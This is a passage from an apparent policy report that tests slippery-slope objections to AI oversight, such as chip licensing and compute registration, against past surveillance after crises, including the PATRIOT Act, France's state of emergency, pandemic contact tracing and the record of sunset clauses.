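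The critics' objection also lacks a clear stopping point. Creating a police force can lead to a police state, as Volokh notes, yet nearly everyone still wants the police. *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (Enoch, 2001) makes a more general argument that slippery-slope arguments depend on the premise that people are bad at keeping to distinctions. If so, people will also be bad at distinguishing good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones, and will end up rejecting reforms they should have accepted.

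### Licences, chips and home computers

Critics who apply this kind of reasoning to AI disagree about where the danger begins. Howard, responding in 2023 to a white paper on frontier AI regulation, thinks it begins with any attempt to make models themselves safe before people use them. His first objection is about power rather than surveillance. He argues that a general-purpose model can always do harm in the wrong hands, so a regulator who wants a guarantee of safety has to stop the public from using it directly. People outside the company then get a restricted service, while insiders keep the full model. He adds that if AI becomes as powerful as safety advocates expect, these insiders could become more powerful than any state, and the board that grants the licences could become the most powerful group of all.

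Howard's second objection is that licensing would not work without surveillance. People play computer games on the same graphics chips that train models, and in 2023 more of that computing capacity was in gaming machines than in AI. Volunteers could connect their machines over the internet, as they had already done for scientific projects such as Folding@Home. Howard quotes the AI policy researcher Yonadav Shavit, who had designed a way to monitor large training runs through the chips. Shavit conceded that exhaustive enforcement would mean policing how people use their personal computers, which he considered unacceptable. Howard argues that a system without such policing would leave a gap that anyone could use.

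How far enforcement must reach depends on where developers can train dangerous models. If they can do so only in a few enormous data centres, a government can inspect those and leave everyone else alone. If training spreads to many smaller sites, inspectors have to cover those too. Engineers might find a way to check how large a training run is without seeing anything private, but a government could still choose a cheaper or more intrusive method.

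Howard supports some regulation. He would regulate harmful applications, protect sensitive sites such as chemical laboratories, and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to those sites. Disclosure is one of the mildest measures the advocates propose. His objection therefore applies to licensing and most restrictions on development, but much less to published safety plans.

Scott Alexander replied to these objections in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He was defending Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China to control how fast AI advances. Plan A goes far beyond modest oversight. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, owners would need permission to resell chips, and either country would eventually be able to halt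 the chips remotely. Critics had called the plan an Orwellian dystopia.

Alexander compares Plan A's regulation of the chip industry with the rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, inspectors visit them, and pharmacists record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. These rules cause a great deal of irritation and occasional shortages, but they have not produced a police state. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance.

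He also says that the largest successful decentralised training run had reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model, and that it used specialised AI chips, not home computers. Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. If that is right, Howard was wrong to think that restrictions on large-scale computing would immediately require surveillance of gamers. The estimate is a weaker guide to the future, since more efficient training methods would reduce the number of machines needed, and it doesn't cover people who run or alter a model someone else has trained.

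Alexander concedes that Plan A has several drawbacks. It would ban training new open-weight models after 2030, although nobody would search private computers for old ones. If consumer hardware production looked likely to double, governments might have to tax or limit it until manufacturers redesigned their chips so they could not train AI. He also admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and leave out the parts that spread it, such as a requirement to publish research methods. That is a slippery slope in Volokh's sense, and Plan A could not prevent it.

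Alexander's drug policy analogy is less reassuring than he suggests. The medicine database records what individual patients take, so it is surveillance as this report defines it, even if most people tolerate it. He also mentions America's prohibition of cocaine, which led to unannounced police raids and street searches. The difference is that legal suppliers cooperate with inspectors and cocaine traffickers do not. Chip makers would probably cooperate too, but people who shared forbidden models might not.

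Not everyone would accept the defence that the state already does worse, either. Alexander points out that the Trump administration introduced bank-style customer checks for some AI chip sales in January 2026 with hardly any protest, and that banks already apply such checks to ordinary transactions. He thinks it bizarre to accept all this and then object to registered data centres. His complaint about inconsistency is fair, but it also illustrates Volokh's mechanism, because the earlier rules have become a reason to think the new ones normal.

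AI chips are more often compared to uranium than to Xanax, and the uranium comparison favours the critics. Non-depleted uranium has two main uses in large quantities, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the fuel without intruding on people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and nobody has yet found a technical method that reliably identifies the dangerous uses without intruding on the rest. Some export controls and customer checks may still be worth having. But anyone who controlled the world's supply of computing power would have extraordinary power over everyone else, and a government that was already becoming less democratic could use it to stay in office permanently. That outcome should be weighed against the disaster the controls are supposed to prevent, because it could be just as lasting and stricter controls make it more likely.

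Supporters of such controls have acknowledged this danger. According to New Humanist, a 2024 report proposing international management of computing power warned that this management could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". The investor Peter Thiel nevertheless derided the report as a blueprint for totalitarianism.

### Asking the advocates to name their limit

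Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", make the most direct case that the argument has no stopping point. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they ask advocates of extraordinary measures where they would stop. Would they restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release, or limit the movement of researchers between countries? If advocates can't answer, Kapoor and Narayanan write, we should expect their demands to grow as AI improves.

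They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has been shown, restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. A measure can have one of these features without the others. An emergency order that forbids a company from publishing its model has all three. A law requiring companies to publish safety plans has at most two, and only weakly.

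Advocates of modest oversight can answer that they would stop before anyone needs permission to build or release a model. Kapoor and Narayanan would have little reason to object, since they list transparency and auditing among the measures on which both sides already agree. But many prominent advocates of oversight want more. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted proof of minimal risk before anyone published a model's weights, and Russell wants licensing.

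In such a case, Volokh thinks it can be rational to judge a proposal by who supports it. Voters rarely have time to work out what will follow from a bill, but they can see that its backers have larger plans. Looking at the backers is a reasonable way to guess what they will ask for next, though it would be a poor reason to reject a factual claim.

Some historical examples support Kapoor and Narayanan's case, and others weaken it. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages. It imposed export controls, proposed that every encryption product include a way for the government to read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and the executive branch later rolled the controls back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. In 1995,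 after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that originally would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. But after the invention of dynamite, a wave of terrorism contributed to the growth of federal surveillance.

The encryption case counts against the claim that controls only ever grow, but it does not show that they will be loosened when they should be. Companies, programmers and eventually millions of customers backed encryption, whereas a secret monitoring programme may have no comparable group of opponents because nobody knows whom it affects.

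Kapoor and Narayanan propose instead to make society more resilient to attacks. Governments would help schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software, and would improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders. They argue that trying to restrict access to dangerous capabilities delays their spread by a few months at most, because competitors and open-weight models soon catch up. If governments neglect resilience, they warn, they will be forced into extraordinary actions that are "more onerous and less effective".

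That warning has the same form as the advocates' argument. Both sides recommend a moderate effort now to avoid a harsh reaction later, and disagree mainly about whether the effort should go into supervising developers or strengthening potential targets. The no-stopping-point objection also applies to resilience. Some risk will remain after every hospital has better software, and Kapoor and Narayanan's recommendations include tracking who has access to dangerous materials, which is a form of surveillance. Resilience does have the advantage that most of the work restricts nobody.

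Dean Ball suggested a different limit in 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*. He wanted legislators to wait until models had clearly shown that they could cause a catastrophe. He argued that waiting is dangerous only if models leap from harmless to catastrophic, nobody controls them properly, and governments remain indifferent while this happens over perhaps six to eighteen months. He found such a leap quite believable, but not the indifference, because governments had taken radical control of the economy and daily life within weeks during the pandemic. The Defense Production Act also gives the president wide powers over industry, and at the extreme the federal government could use it to seize every leading laboratory's computers and intellectual property.

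A rule that demands evidence before each new control would slow any slide towards stronger ones. But Ball's example also supports the advocates' second premise. If a frightened government can take over daily life within weeks, there is reason to fear what it would do after an AI disaster. Ball wrote that the federal government tends to "lash out aggressively" when it feels threatened. His argument is reassuring only if the evidence comes from tests and small incidents, so that legislators have time to think. If the first clear evidence is the disaster itself, the government could impose harsh controls with the same speed that he relies on.

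### Words that a government can stretch

Even a firm limit may fail if officials can decide what its terms mean. Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, which he published on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026, after the government blacklisted Anthropic. He thinks ambitious rulers would abuse any regulation built on terms such as "catastrophic risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk". Under such rules, he argues, officials could call a model manipulative if it criticises the president's tariffs, a threat to national security if it refuses to help with mass surveillance, or an autonomy risk if it has its own sense of right and wrong.

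Patel considers Anthropic naive for supporting regulation. In 2024 the company asked for rules that were as surgical as possible, but he quotes a later document in which it says the right model for the most advanced systems may be "closer to nuclear energy or financial regulation". To a critic, this is a clear example of people supporting a first step with a larger one already in mind.

Patel's evidence supports a slightly different conclusion, though, which is that the absence of an AI statute gives little protection. The government threatened Anthropic with two laws that had nothing to do with AI: the 2018 supply-chain provision behind the blacklisting, and the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. A government willing to stretch such laws doesn't need an AI statute. Patel replies that a purpose-built system would make the abuse easier still. This seems right for licensing,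 because a regulator who can refuse a licence can threaten to do so for political reasons.

The danger is smaller where a law doesn't give officials the power to approve or reject models. If a company only has to publish its safety plan, a hostile official can dispute what the plan says about catastrophic risk but can't use the dispute to keep a model off the market. Legislators can also define catastrophic risk. Ball's essay describes SB 1047 as concerned with harms of around $500 million. Officials could still argue about whether a model might cause that much harm, but they would have difficulty applying such a definition to a chatbot's opinion of tariffs.

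Patel would prefer to ban certain destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and to pass laws against the government's own abuse of the technology. He admits that some regulation is probably inevitable and that he doesn't know how to design a system that wouldn't tempt a government to misuse it. His preferred approach could also require surveillance. To enforce a ban on a harmful use, police have to find the people breaking it, whereas an inspector can check a developer without watching any users.

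### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Critics often cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom to show where the argument leads. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had been easy to make at home. Among billions of people, a few would have used them, and no ordinary police force could have stopped them all in time.

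Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious cooperation problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones. He examines extremely effective preventive policing as a remedy for dangers that a small group could unleash. He illustrates it with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers review it.

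This passage has become the standard end point because, if one person can destroy civilisation, even a very small remaining risk per person is unacceptable, and the reasoning continues until somebody is watching everyone. The emergency would be so disastrous that there is no limit to the controls it could justify.

But Bostrom treats the hypothesis that the world is vulnerable in this way as an open question, and thinks only that nobody should be confident that it is false. He also doesn't recommend building the panopticon now. He argues that if the hypothesis is true, there is a strong reason to want the ability to police and govern so effectively, but that other considerations might outweigh it. One is the danger that such a system would make oppression easier, and he notes that building it creates a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on.

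His argument is also about the technology rather than regulation. If a black ball exists, there will be pressure to watch everyone whether or not a state once required safety plans. If none exists, later controls will remove less and less risk, and a sensible person would stop adding them. So the hypothesis is a reason to worry about surveillance in general, but it doesn't show that modest oversight is the first step towards it. An advocate could say that oversight matters more in a vulnerable world, because stopping a company from releasing a black ball is the only alternative to monitoring everyone who might pick it up. But modest oversight doesn't include the power to stop a release, so that reply leads directly to licensing.

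### Writing the stopping point in advance

If the advocates' reasoning sets no reliable limit on oversight, a law could set one. Volokh proposes constitutional rights for this purpose. People who accept gun registration but fear confiscation have less reason to oppose registration if the courts would strike down confiscation. Without such a guarantee, a useful measure may fail because too many of its natural supporters fear what comes next, a problem Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* explains his suggestion that legislators can also avoid this problem by combining proposals from opposing sides, so that neither side looks like the winner. An AI bill could combine audits for developers with a ban on warrantless searches of people's chatbot conversations, which would make the advocates' claim to be protecting liberty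 much easier to believe.

A legislature can repeal its own promises, and it is most likely to do so after a disaster. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman tried to design a rule for that situation in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the September 2001 attacks. He feared a cycle in which each attack brought repressive laws, the laws failed to prevent the next attack, and politicians responded with even more repression. This is a version of the no-stopping-point objection in which each new step follows a disaster.

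Ackerman proposed giving the government strong powers for a short time and making them progressively harder to keep. The president could act alone for only a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months. Each further two-month extension would need a larger majority, first 60 per cent, then 70, then 80. At that stage, 21 members of a chamber of 100 could end the emergency by blocking another extension. If the legislature did nothing, the normal law would return.

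Ackerman's critics objected that the early stages would already do serious harm. The powers he had in mind included detaining people without the evidence that criminal law normally requires, and David Cole argued that it was wrong to lock up people whom nobody had good reason to suspect, however soon the power expired. Cole also trusted judges more than legislative votes. Legislators may find it easy to renew a measure that burdens an unpopular minority, and a member who votes to end an emergency risks being blamed for the next attack. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge doubted that anyone could keep separate emergency rules from affecting the ordinary constitution. Ackerman answered the general complaint by arguing that governments will act after a terrible attack whatever scholars say, and that without a framework they may claim the powers of a wartime president with no end date.

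For AI, Ackerman's rule would be most useful in severe cases, where a government seizes data centres or starts to monitor private computing. It would not apply to a harsh statute passed without a declared emergency. Such a statute would need its own sunset clause, and even carefully debated AI laws can lack one. According to New Humanist, the European Union's AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no firm expiry date that would force legislators to vote on it again.

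## Surveillance powers after past crises

An expiry date is worth fighting for only if governments would otherwise keep the powers they gain in a disaster, as the advocates' second premise assumes. The closest tests of that assumption are terrorist attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic. The relevant questions in each case are how quickly the government got its new power, whether anyone had prepared it beforehand, whom it covered, what it achieved and whether it ended.

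### The PATRIOT Act and the telephone records

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The Senate had passed a forerunner on 13 September. *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (Wong, 2005), a draft history of the law, reports that senators received the forerunner's text only half an hour before the debate, which lasted about thirty minutes. Among other things, the forerunner extended to the internet a type of order that lets investigators record whom a person telephones.

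Congress could move this fast because much of the material was ready. Law enforcement agencies had been asking for many of the measures for years, and part of the forerunner had passed the Senate eighteen months before the attacks. Wong says nearly half of it had passed, but the senator he cites said only "some". Friedman's remark about the ideas that are lying around fits this case, and the ideas available were not moderate.

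But the administration did not get everything it wanted. *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008) argues that urgency weakens a president as well as a legislature, because a leader who needs a law quickly has to make concessions. The administration's first draft would have let the attorney general detain any foreigner indefinitely on national security grounds, without judicial review. The House Judiciary Committee refused to take it up, even though the president's own party controlled the committee. The final law allowed seven days' detention and gave detainees a right to judicial review. Legislators also insisted on expiry dates for many of the most controversial powers. When a White House negotiator objected, Senator Tom Daschle asked whether the president would veto the bill over the expiry dates, and the negotiator conceded that he would not.

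Vermeule gives a similar example from Britain. After the London bombings of July 2005, Prime Minister Tony Blair asked Parliament to let police hold terrorism suspects for up to 90 days. Members of his own party rebelled, and the government lost the vote. Parliament instead allowed 28 days, which was still double the previous limit of 14. Vermeule distinguishes between what a government asks for and what the law previously allowed. His evidence shows that frightened legislatures do bargain over the government's request. The advocates' premise, however, depends on the comparison with previous law, because people lose liberty relative to what they had before.

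Section 215 became the most notorious part of the PATRIOT Act. It changed the rules for obtaining business records in foreign intelligence and terrorism investigations. According to *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021), a report for Congress, investigators before the September 11 attacks could get records from only four kinds of business, such as hotels and car-hire firms, and needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 let them demand "any tangible things" as long as they wanted the material for an authorised investigation. Congress later also required them to have reasonable grounds to think the material was relevant.

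From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) used Section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect the records of domestic telephone calls in bulk. It kept the numbers, dates, times and lengths of calls for five years, but did not record the conversations. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant to terrorism investigations because some of the records might be. Brookings (2016) observed that Congress had meant to help investigators pursue specific, named suspects. A government oversight board later wrote that the programme bore "almost no resemblance" to what Section 215 describes (quoted in Techdirt, 2014).

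The NSA started collecting bulk records soon after the attacks and, as Liu notes, did not use Section 215 at first. This makes Vermeule's account less reassuring. While legislators were bargaining over the wording of a statute, the NSA built the largest programme without it. Five years later, officials found a legal basis for the programme in words that Congress had passed for another purpose.

The oversight board was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive-branch agency whose chairman described its role in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014). Its January 2014 report concluded that the telephone programme had shown minimal value. The board had access to classified briefings but found no threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The programme had not directly helped to uncover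 any previously unknown plot, according to findings collected by Free Government Information, which also lists dissents by two board members. A separate group advising President Obama thought investigators could readily have obtained the useful information with ordinary, targeted orders.

The board reached these conclusions only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the programme in 2013. It recommended that the government end bulk collection. A year later, its progress report listed that recommendation as "Not implemented", Common Dreams (2015) reported.

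Section 215's expiry date then forced Congress to decide whether to renew it. Congress had first set the section to lapse at the end of 2005 and had extended it at least six times by 2011, sometimes for only a few months. The leaks made another routine extension impossible, and the section expired on 1 June 2015. The next day, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored it with new limits. Investigators now had to name a person, account, device or similar identifier, and could no longer demand all of a telephone company's records or all records from a particular state. They could still follow a chain of calls. In Liu's example, if Alice rang Bob, and Bob also rang Charles, an order naming Alice's number could produce the records of both calls.

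Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* argues that the deadline decided the outcome, because the new law came two years after the leaks and the programme might have survived intact without a deadline. This seems right, but several earlier deadlines had passed without stopping bulk collection, and the difference this time was that the public knew what Congress was renewing.

Section 215 expired again on 15 March 2020, and this time Congress did not renew it. Its value had fallen further by then. In 2018 the NSA announced that telephone companies had sent it records it had no authority to receive, and that it was deleting three years' worth of records. The House passed a bill that would have renewed Section 215 but abolished the telephone programme. The Senate passed a different version, and the two chambers never reached agreement, according to Liu and the digital rights group EFF. The day after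 the expiry, a senator quoted in the Congressional Record (2020) hoped for a "brief lapse" and wanted the powers back that week, but a year later Congress had still not renewed them.

The lapse almost completely reversed the legal change, but surveillance can continue well after a law expires. The rules on business records returned to their wording of 25 October 2001, with the four kinds of business and the stricter test. However, the Department of Justice pointed out that an exception in the expiry clause let officials keep using the old powers in investigations that had begun before the deadline. Lawfare's *On the Oddity of the Patriot Act Sunset Provisions* had described this exception before the 2015 deadline and warned that some terrorism investigations stay open for years. The Cato Institute worried at the time that officials could also move the collection from an expired power to a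 permanent one.

### France's state of emergency

On the night of 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency within hours. He could act that quickly because the powers already existed in a 1955 law passed during the war in Algeria. Officials could order searches of homes at any hour without a judge's warrant, confine people to house arrest, ban gatherings and close meeting places. A week later Parliament extended the emergency for three months and updated the law, with the National Assembly voting 551 to 6 in favour.

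Unlike the PATRIOT Act, these were strictly emergency powers, and they reached far fewer people than the NSA's telephone programme. Officials used them against individuals they suspected, but the suspicion could be weak and did not have to concern terrorism. Before the United Nations climate conference in Paris that December, the government put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest. In the first few months, police carried out more than 3,000 searches without warrants, which led to only a handful of terrorism investigations. Supporters of the emergency could answer that the searches disrupted plots that never reached a court, but outsiders can hardly test that claim.

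On 14 July 2016, Hollande announced that he would let the emergency lapse later that month. That evening, a man drove a lorry into a crowd celebrating the national holiday in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament extended the emergency again, by 489 votes to 26 in the National Assembly. This majority and the one for the earlier extension were both well above the 80 per cent that Ackerman's emergency constitution would eventually require, so his rule would not have stopped either extension. A rising threshold restrains a government only if a substantial minority of legislators wants the emergency to end, and a new attack can quickly change those legislators' minds.

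The courts did set some limits. In February 2016 the Constitutional Council struck down the power to copy data from computers that police found during searches. After the Nice attack, Parliament restored the power but required a judge to approve the use of the data.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, nearly two years after it began. Two days earlier, a new counterterrorism law had put milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials could still search homes, but only with a judge's approval and to prevent terrorism. Instead of house arrest, they could forbid someone to leave their town and make them report to the police. They could also set up security zones around public events and close places of worship. These provisions were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them once and made them permanent in July 2021.

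The closest French equivalent to the NSA programme came from a different law, the Intelligence Act of July 2015, which Parliament passed before the November attacks. It let the intelligence services use software to search communications data for patterns that might indicate a terrorist threat. This began as an experiment due to end in 2018, but Parliament extended it twice and then made it permanent in the same law of July 2021. France ended the emergency but kept its main peacetime successors, although both had expiry dates. This left the state with weaker powers than it had during the emergency in 2015, but stronger ones than in 2014.

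### Tracking the pandemic

COVID-19 led to a great deal of surveillance very quickly, and most of it stopped. Health officials were looking for people who might be infected, not for criminals, but the tracking covered more people than most counterterrorism powers do.

In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, an app that used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near one another, so officials could trace an infected person's contacts. Nothing like it had existed before. Ministers assured the public that the government would use the data only for contact tracing, and by the end of the year almost 80 per cent of residents had joined. In January 2021 a minister told Parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations under the general code of criminal procedure. The police had already tried to use it in a murder case. After public anger, Parliament passed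 a law that limited police use of the data to investigations of seven categories of serious crime.

The police gained access without any change in the law, because an existing power covered any data the state held. Ministers had apparently overlooked that power when they made their promise. Singapore wound the programme down in 2023 and deleted the data, except for the records from the murder case. By then, police had already used the data in a way the public had been told was impossible.

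In March 2020, less than a month after Israel's first COVID-19 case, the government passed emergency regulations overnight that let the Shin Bet, its internal security service, use mobile phone data to identify people who had been near an infected person. Within days, the service was tracking infected people with an existing, largely secret database of communications data from the whole population, which it had built up to prevent terrorism.

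The method was less accurate than ordinary contact tracing, because phone location data cannot reliably show whether two people were in the same room. Israel's state comptroller found that people quarantined because of the tracking were much less likely to be infected than people identified by human tracers. Many Israelis complained that they had been quarantined by mistake.

In April 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the tracking could not continue for long unless the Knesset, Israel's parliament, authorised it by statute, which the Knesset then did. In March 2021 the court limited the tracking to infected people who refused to cooperate with human tracers. The government revived wider tracking that November, when the Omicron variant appeared, and dropped it within a week. The court had restricted only this use of the database, which the Shin Bet kept for its original purpose.

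Norway's experience was the most reassuring, because a regulator with the power to ban the surveillance ended it in about two months, while the pandemic was still going on. Norway's health institute launched an app called Smittestopp in April 2020, which stored users' locations on a central server. In June the data protection authority told the institute that it intended to ban this, because the country had few infections and the benefit did not justify the intrusion. The institute stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. Later that year it released a replacement that kept the record of contacts on each person's phone.

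These cases bear on the proposal to register people who own or rent powerful chips. In Singapore and Israel, the existence of the data mattered more than why it was collected. A government's register for supervising the AI industry would be available the day after a disaster, and might shape the response as the Shin Bet's database did.

### How often sunset clauses work

Civil libertarians often ask for a sunset clause when they can't stop a law. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) explains why this should help. In the United States, a president can veto the repeal of a permanent power, and legislators then need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. A power with a sunset clause expires unless legislators renew it, so a simple majority in either chamber can end it. The government also has to justify the power in public each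 time it seeks renewal.

Lauenroth supports this by comparing two laws. The authorisation for military force that Congress passed three days after the September 2001 attacks has no expiry date. Congress had narrowed the White House's draft to cover only those responsible for the attacks and anyone who harboured them, but President Obama later relied on the authorisation to fight Islamic State when Congress wouldn't pass a new one. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has an expiry date and has prompted repeated public debate, but Congress has renewed it.

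Researchers have little systematic evidence on how often sunset clauses end a power. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, noted a dearth of empirical studies of temporary laws in general. The PATRIOT Act provides a small sample, with sixteen sections originally due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made fourteen permanent and extended the other two, Section 215 and a provision on wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. Those two, one in eight of the original sixteen, lapsed in 2020, more than eighteen years after the Act passed.

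Legislators sometimes renew surveillance powers with little scrutiny. A related provision from 2004 allowed surveillance of foreigners suspected of terrorism without evidence linking them to any group. According to Liu, the Department of Justice acknowledged in September 2009 that it had never used this power in an investigation. Congress kept renewing it until 2020.

Sunset clauses have also been weak checks in Australia and Britain. In *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016) examined the Australian intelligence service's powers to question and detain people. They concluded from past renewals that neither the sunset clause nor the official review attached to it was likely to have much effect. In Britain, the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, subject to renewal by Parliament.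 According to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, only four members of the House of Lords spoke in the 2003 renewal debate, including the minister who had proposed the renewal. In 2006, 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing the law that had replaced the detention power. The government gave up indefinite detention because Britain's highest court ruled in December 2004 that it violated human rights.

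Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that sunset clauses help create the lasting powers they are meant to prevent. Legislators who have doubts about a harsh law vote for it because it is temporary. They expect the threat to have passed by the expiry date, but it remains and the president still dominates the debate, so they renew the law.

Lauenroth replies that such critics confuse correlation with cause. He is probably right about the PATRIOT Act, which passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1 and would surely have passed without expiry dates. Berman was also writing before the 2015 reform and the 2020 lapse. But her argument could apply to an AI emergency law with a narrow majority, where a promise to reconsider it in three years might win the last few votes.

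In the successful cases, overseers could find out how the surveillance was being used. American legislators in 2015 faced a deadline and had learned from a leak how officials were using the power. Norway's regulator could examine the app. A sunset clause on AI surveillance would therefore be much more useful if the law also required the government to publish how many people it had monitored and what it had found.

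### Higgs against Posner and Vermeule

The best-known statement of the ratchet is in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), where the economic historian Robert Higgs set out to explain how the US government, which began with few powers, became so large in the twentieth century. According to the Independent Institute's summary, he argues that a series of national crises eroded the traditional barriers to the government's growth and left legacies that outlasted each crisis.

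Higgs divides an episode into five stages. Government grows at its normal rate before the crisis, expands quickly when the crisis comes, stays large for a while, retrenches, and then returns to its normal rate of growth. In the simplified diagram that the Independent Institute describes, the ratchet arises because retrenchment happens about as fast as expansion but doesn't last as long. If government expands for four years and retrenches at the same speed for three, about a quarter of the expansion remains, and normal growth continues from that higher level.

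Ideology is a large part of this theory. People get used to the new powers and revise their idea of what a government may do, which makes the next expansion easier. Higgs mainly studied the world wars and the Depression, and he focused on economic controls and the loss of economic liberty. His theory therefore applies most directly to measures such as licensing AI developers or seizing their computers. Applying it to monitoring private people is an extension, although a natural one.

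In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) reject the ratchet theory, which holds that the power the executive gains in an emergency never fully recedes. Opponents had used the theory against their view that courts should defer to the executive in an emergency. They reply that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets power rise in a crisis and stops it from falling afterwards. They add that the theory seems to assume that people agree to emergency measures without foreseeing that they will last. They accept that executive power has grown over the long run, but argue that technological and demographic change explain this better than a succession of emergencies, and that individual rights have grown over the same period.

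In *Emergencies and political change*, a reply to another legal scholar, Posner and Vermeule agree that a crisis can widen what is politically possible, and add that some of the new possibilities are good.

At least two mechanisms may explain why power grows more easily than it shrinks. The legal scholar Neal Katyal, whom Lauenroth quotes, describes a "ratchet-and-lock scheme" in which a president reads a vague statute broadly, the courts defer to that reading, and the president then vetoes any attempt to reverse it. This mechanism depends on American institutions. The second is secrecy. USA Today reported in 2006 that the NSA was collecting domestic call records, and civil liberties groups went to court over it. But the government's use of Section 215 for this purpose stayed secret until 2013, so opponents could hardly raise it when Congress renewed the section.

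| Case | What existed beforehand | What happened to the power | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen PATRIOT Act sections | Many earlier proposals | Permanent after about four years | Higgs |
| Section 215 and bulk telephone records | A narrower law on business records | Bulk collection ended in 2015; the section lapsed in 2020 | Higgs for over a decade, then Posner and Vermeule |
| French state of emergency | A law of 1955 | Ended in 2017, with milder versions now permanent | Higgs |
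| Singapore's TraceTogether | Nothing similar, but a general police power to obtain data | Closed in 2023 and nearly all data deleted | Mostly Posner and Vermeule |
| Israeli phone tracking | A counterterrorism database | Health use ended; the database remains | Posner and Vermeule on the health use |
| Norway's Smittestopp | Nothing similar | Stopped and deleted within about two months | Posner and Vermeule |

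France fits Higgs's diagram almost exactly, with a rapid expansion followed by an incomplete retreat. Posner and Vermeule could answer that the attacks had revealed a real and continuing danger, and that a sensible legislature would have strengthened the ordinary law anyway. The case can't settle this, because a ratchet and a justified response to new information would look the same from outside. The distinction matters less for advocates of AI oversight, who need to show only that people would lose liberty for a long time, whether or not the loss was justified.

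The objection about technology matters more to them. If cheap storage and smartphones would have led governments to collect bulk data even without an attack, the attack only made them start sooner. In the inequality, some of H₀ would then occur with or without a catastrophe, so preventing the catastrophe would not avoid that part.

The terrorism cases favour Higgs and the pandemic cases mostly favour his critics, perhaps because officials can count infections and see when a pandemic is fading. A terrorist threat has no such visible end, as Hollande found when he tried to lift the emergency. An attack using an AI model would resemble terrorism in this respect, because the police would be looking for a hidden culprit, copies of the model might still be in circulation, and no one could announce that the danger was over. If the AI catastrophe were a pandemic, governments might impose both pandemic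 and counter-terrorism surveillance, and the search for whoever caused it could continue long after the infections had stopped.

All of this evidence comes from well-known cases, and most of them are well known because governments gained a great deal of power. Few people write about disasters after which the authorities did nothing unusual, or about bills that died in committee. Higgs did include one such episode, the depression of the 1890s, when the US government resisted most demands to expand. He attributed this to the beliefs of the people in charge, so his theory doesn't predict that every crisis will enlarge the state. Secrecy biases the record in the opposite direction. If Snowden hadn't leaked the documents, Section 215 might still look like a modest power over business records, and there may be other laws like it. The three histories show that surveillance after a disaster can last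 for many years, especially when the disaster is an attack. To estimate how likely that is, researchers would need a full list of crises, including those that didn't change the law.

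## Disasters that struck where rules already existed

Long-lasting surveillance after a disaster supports the advocates' second premise, but showing a softening effect requires cases in which a rule adopted beforehand made the response milder. Three American laws, one each on wiretaps, laboratories and banks, were in force in the autumn of 2001, when terrorists attacked New York and Washington and someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. A fourth set of rules, on genetic engineering, never faced a disaster, but its history shows what can happen to light rules when none occurs.

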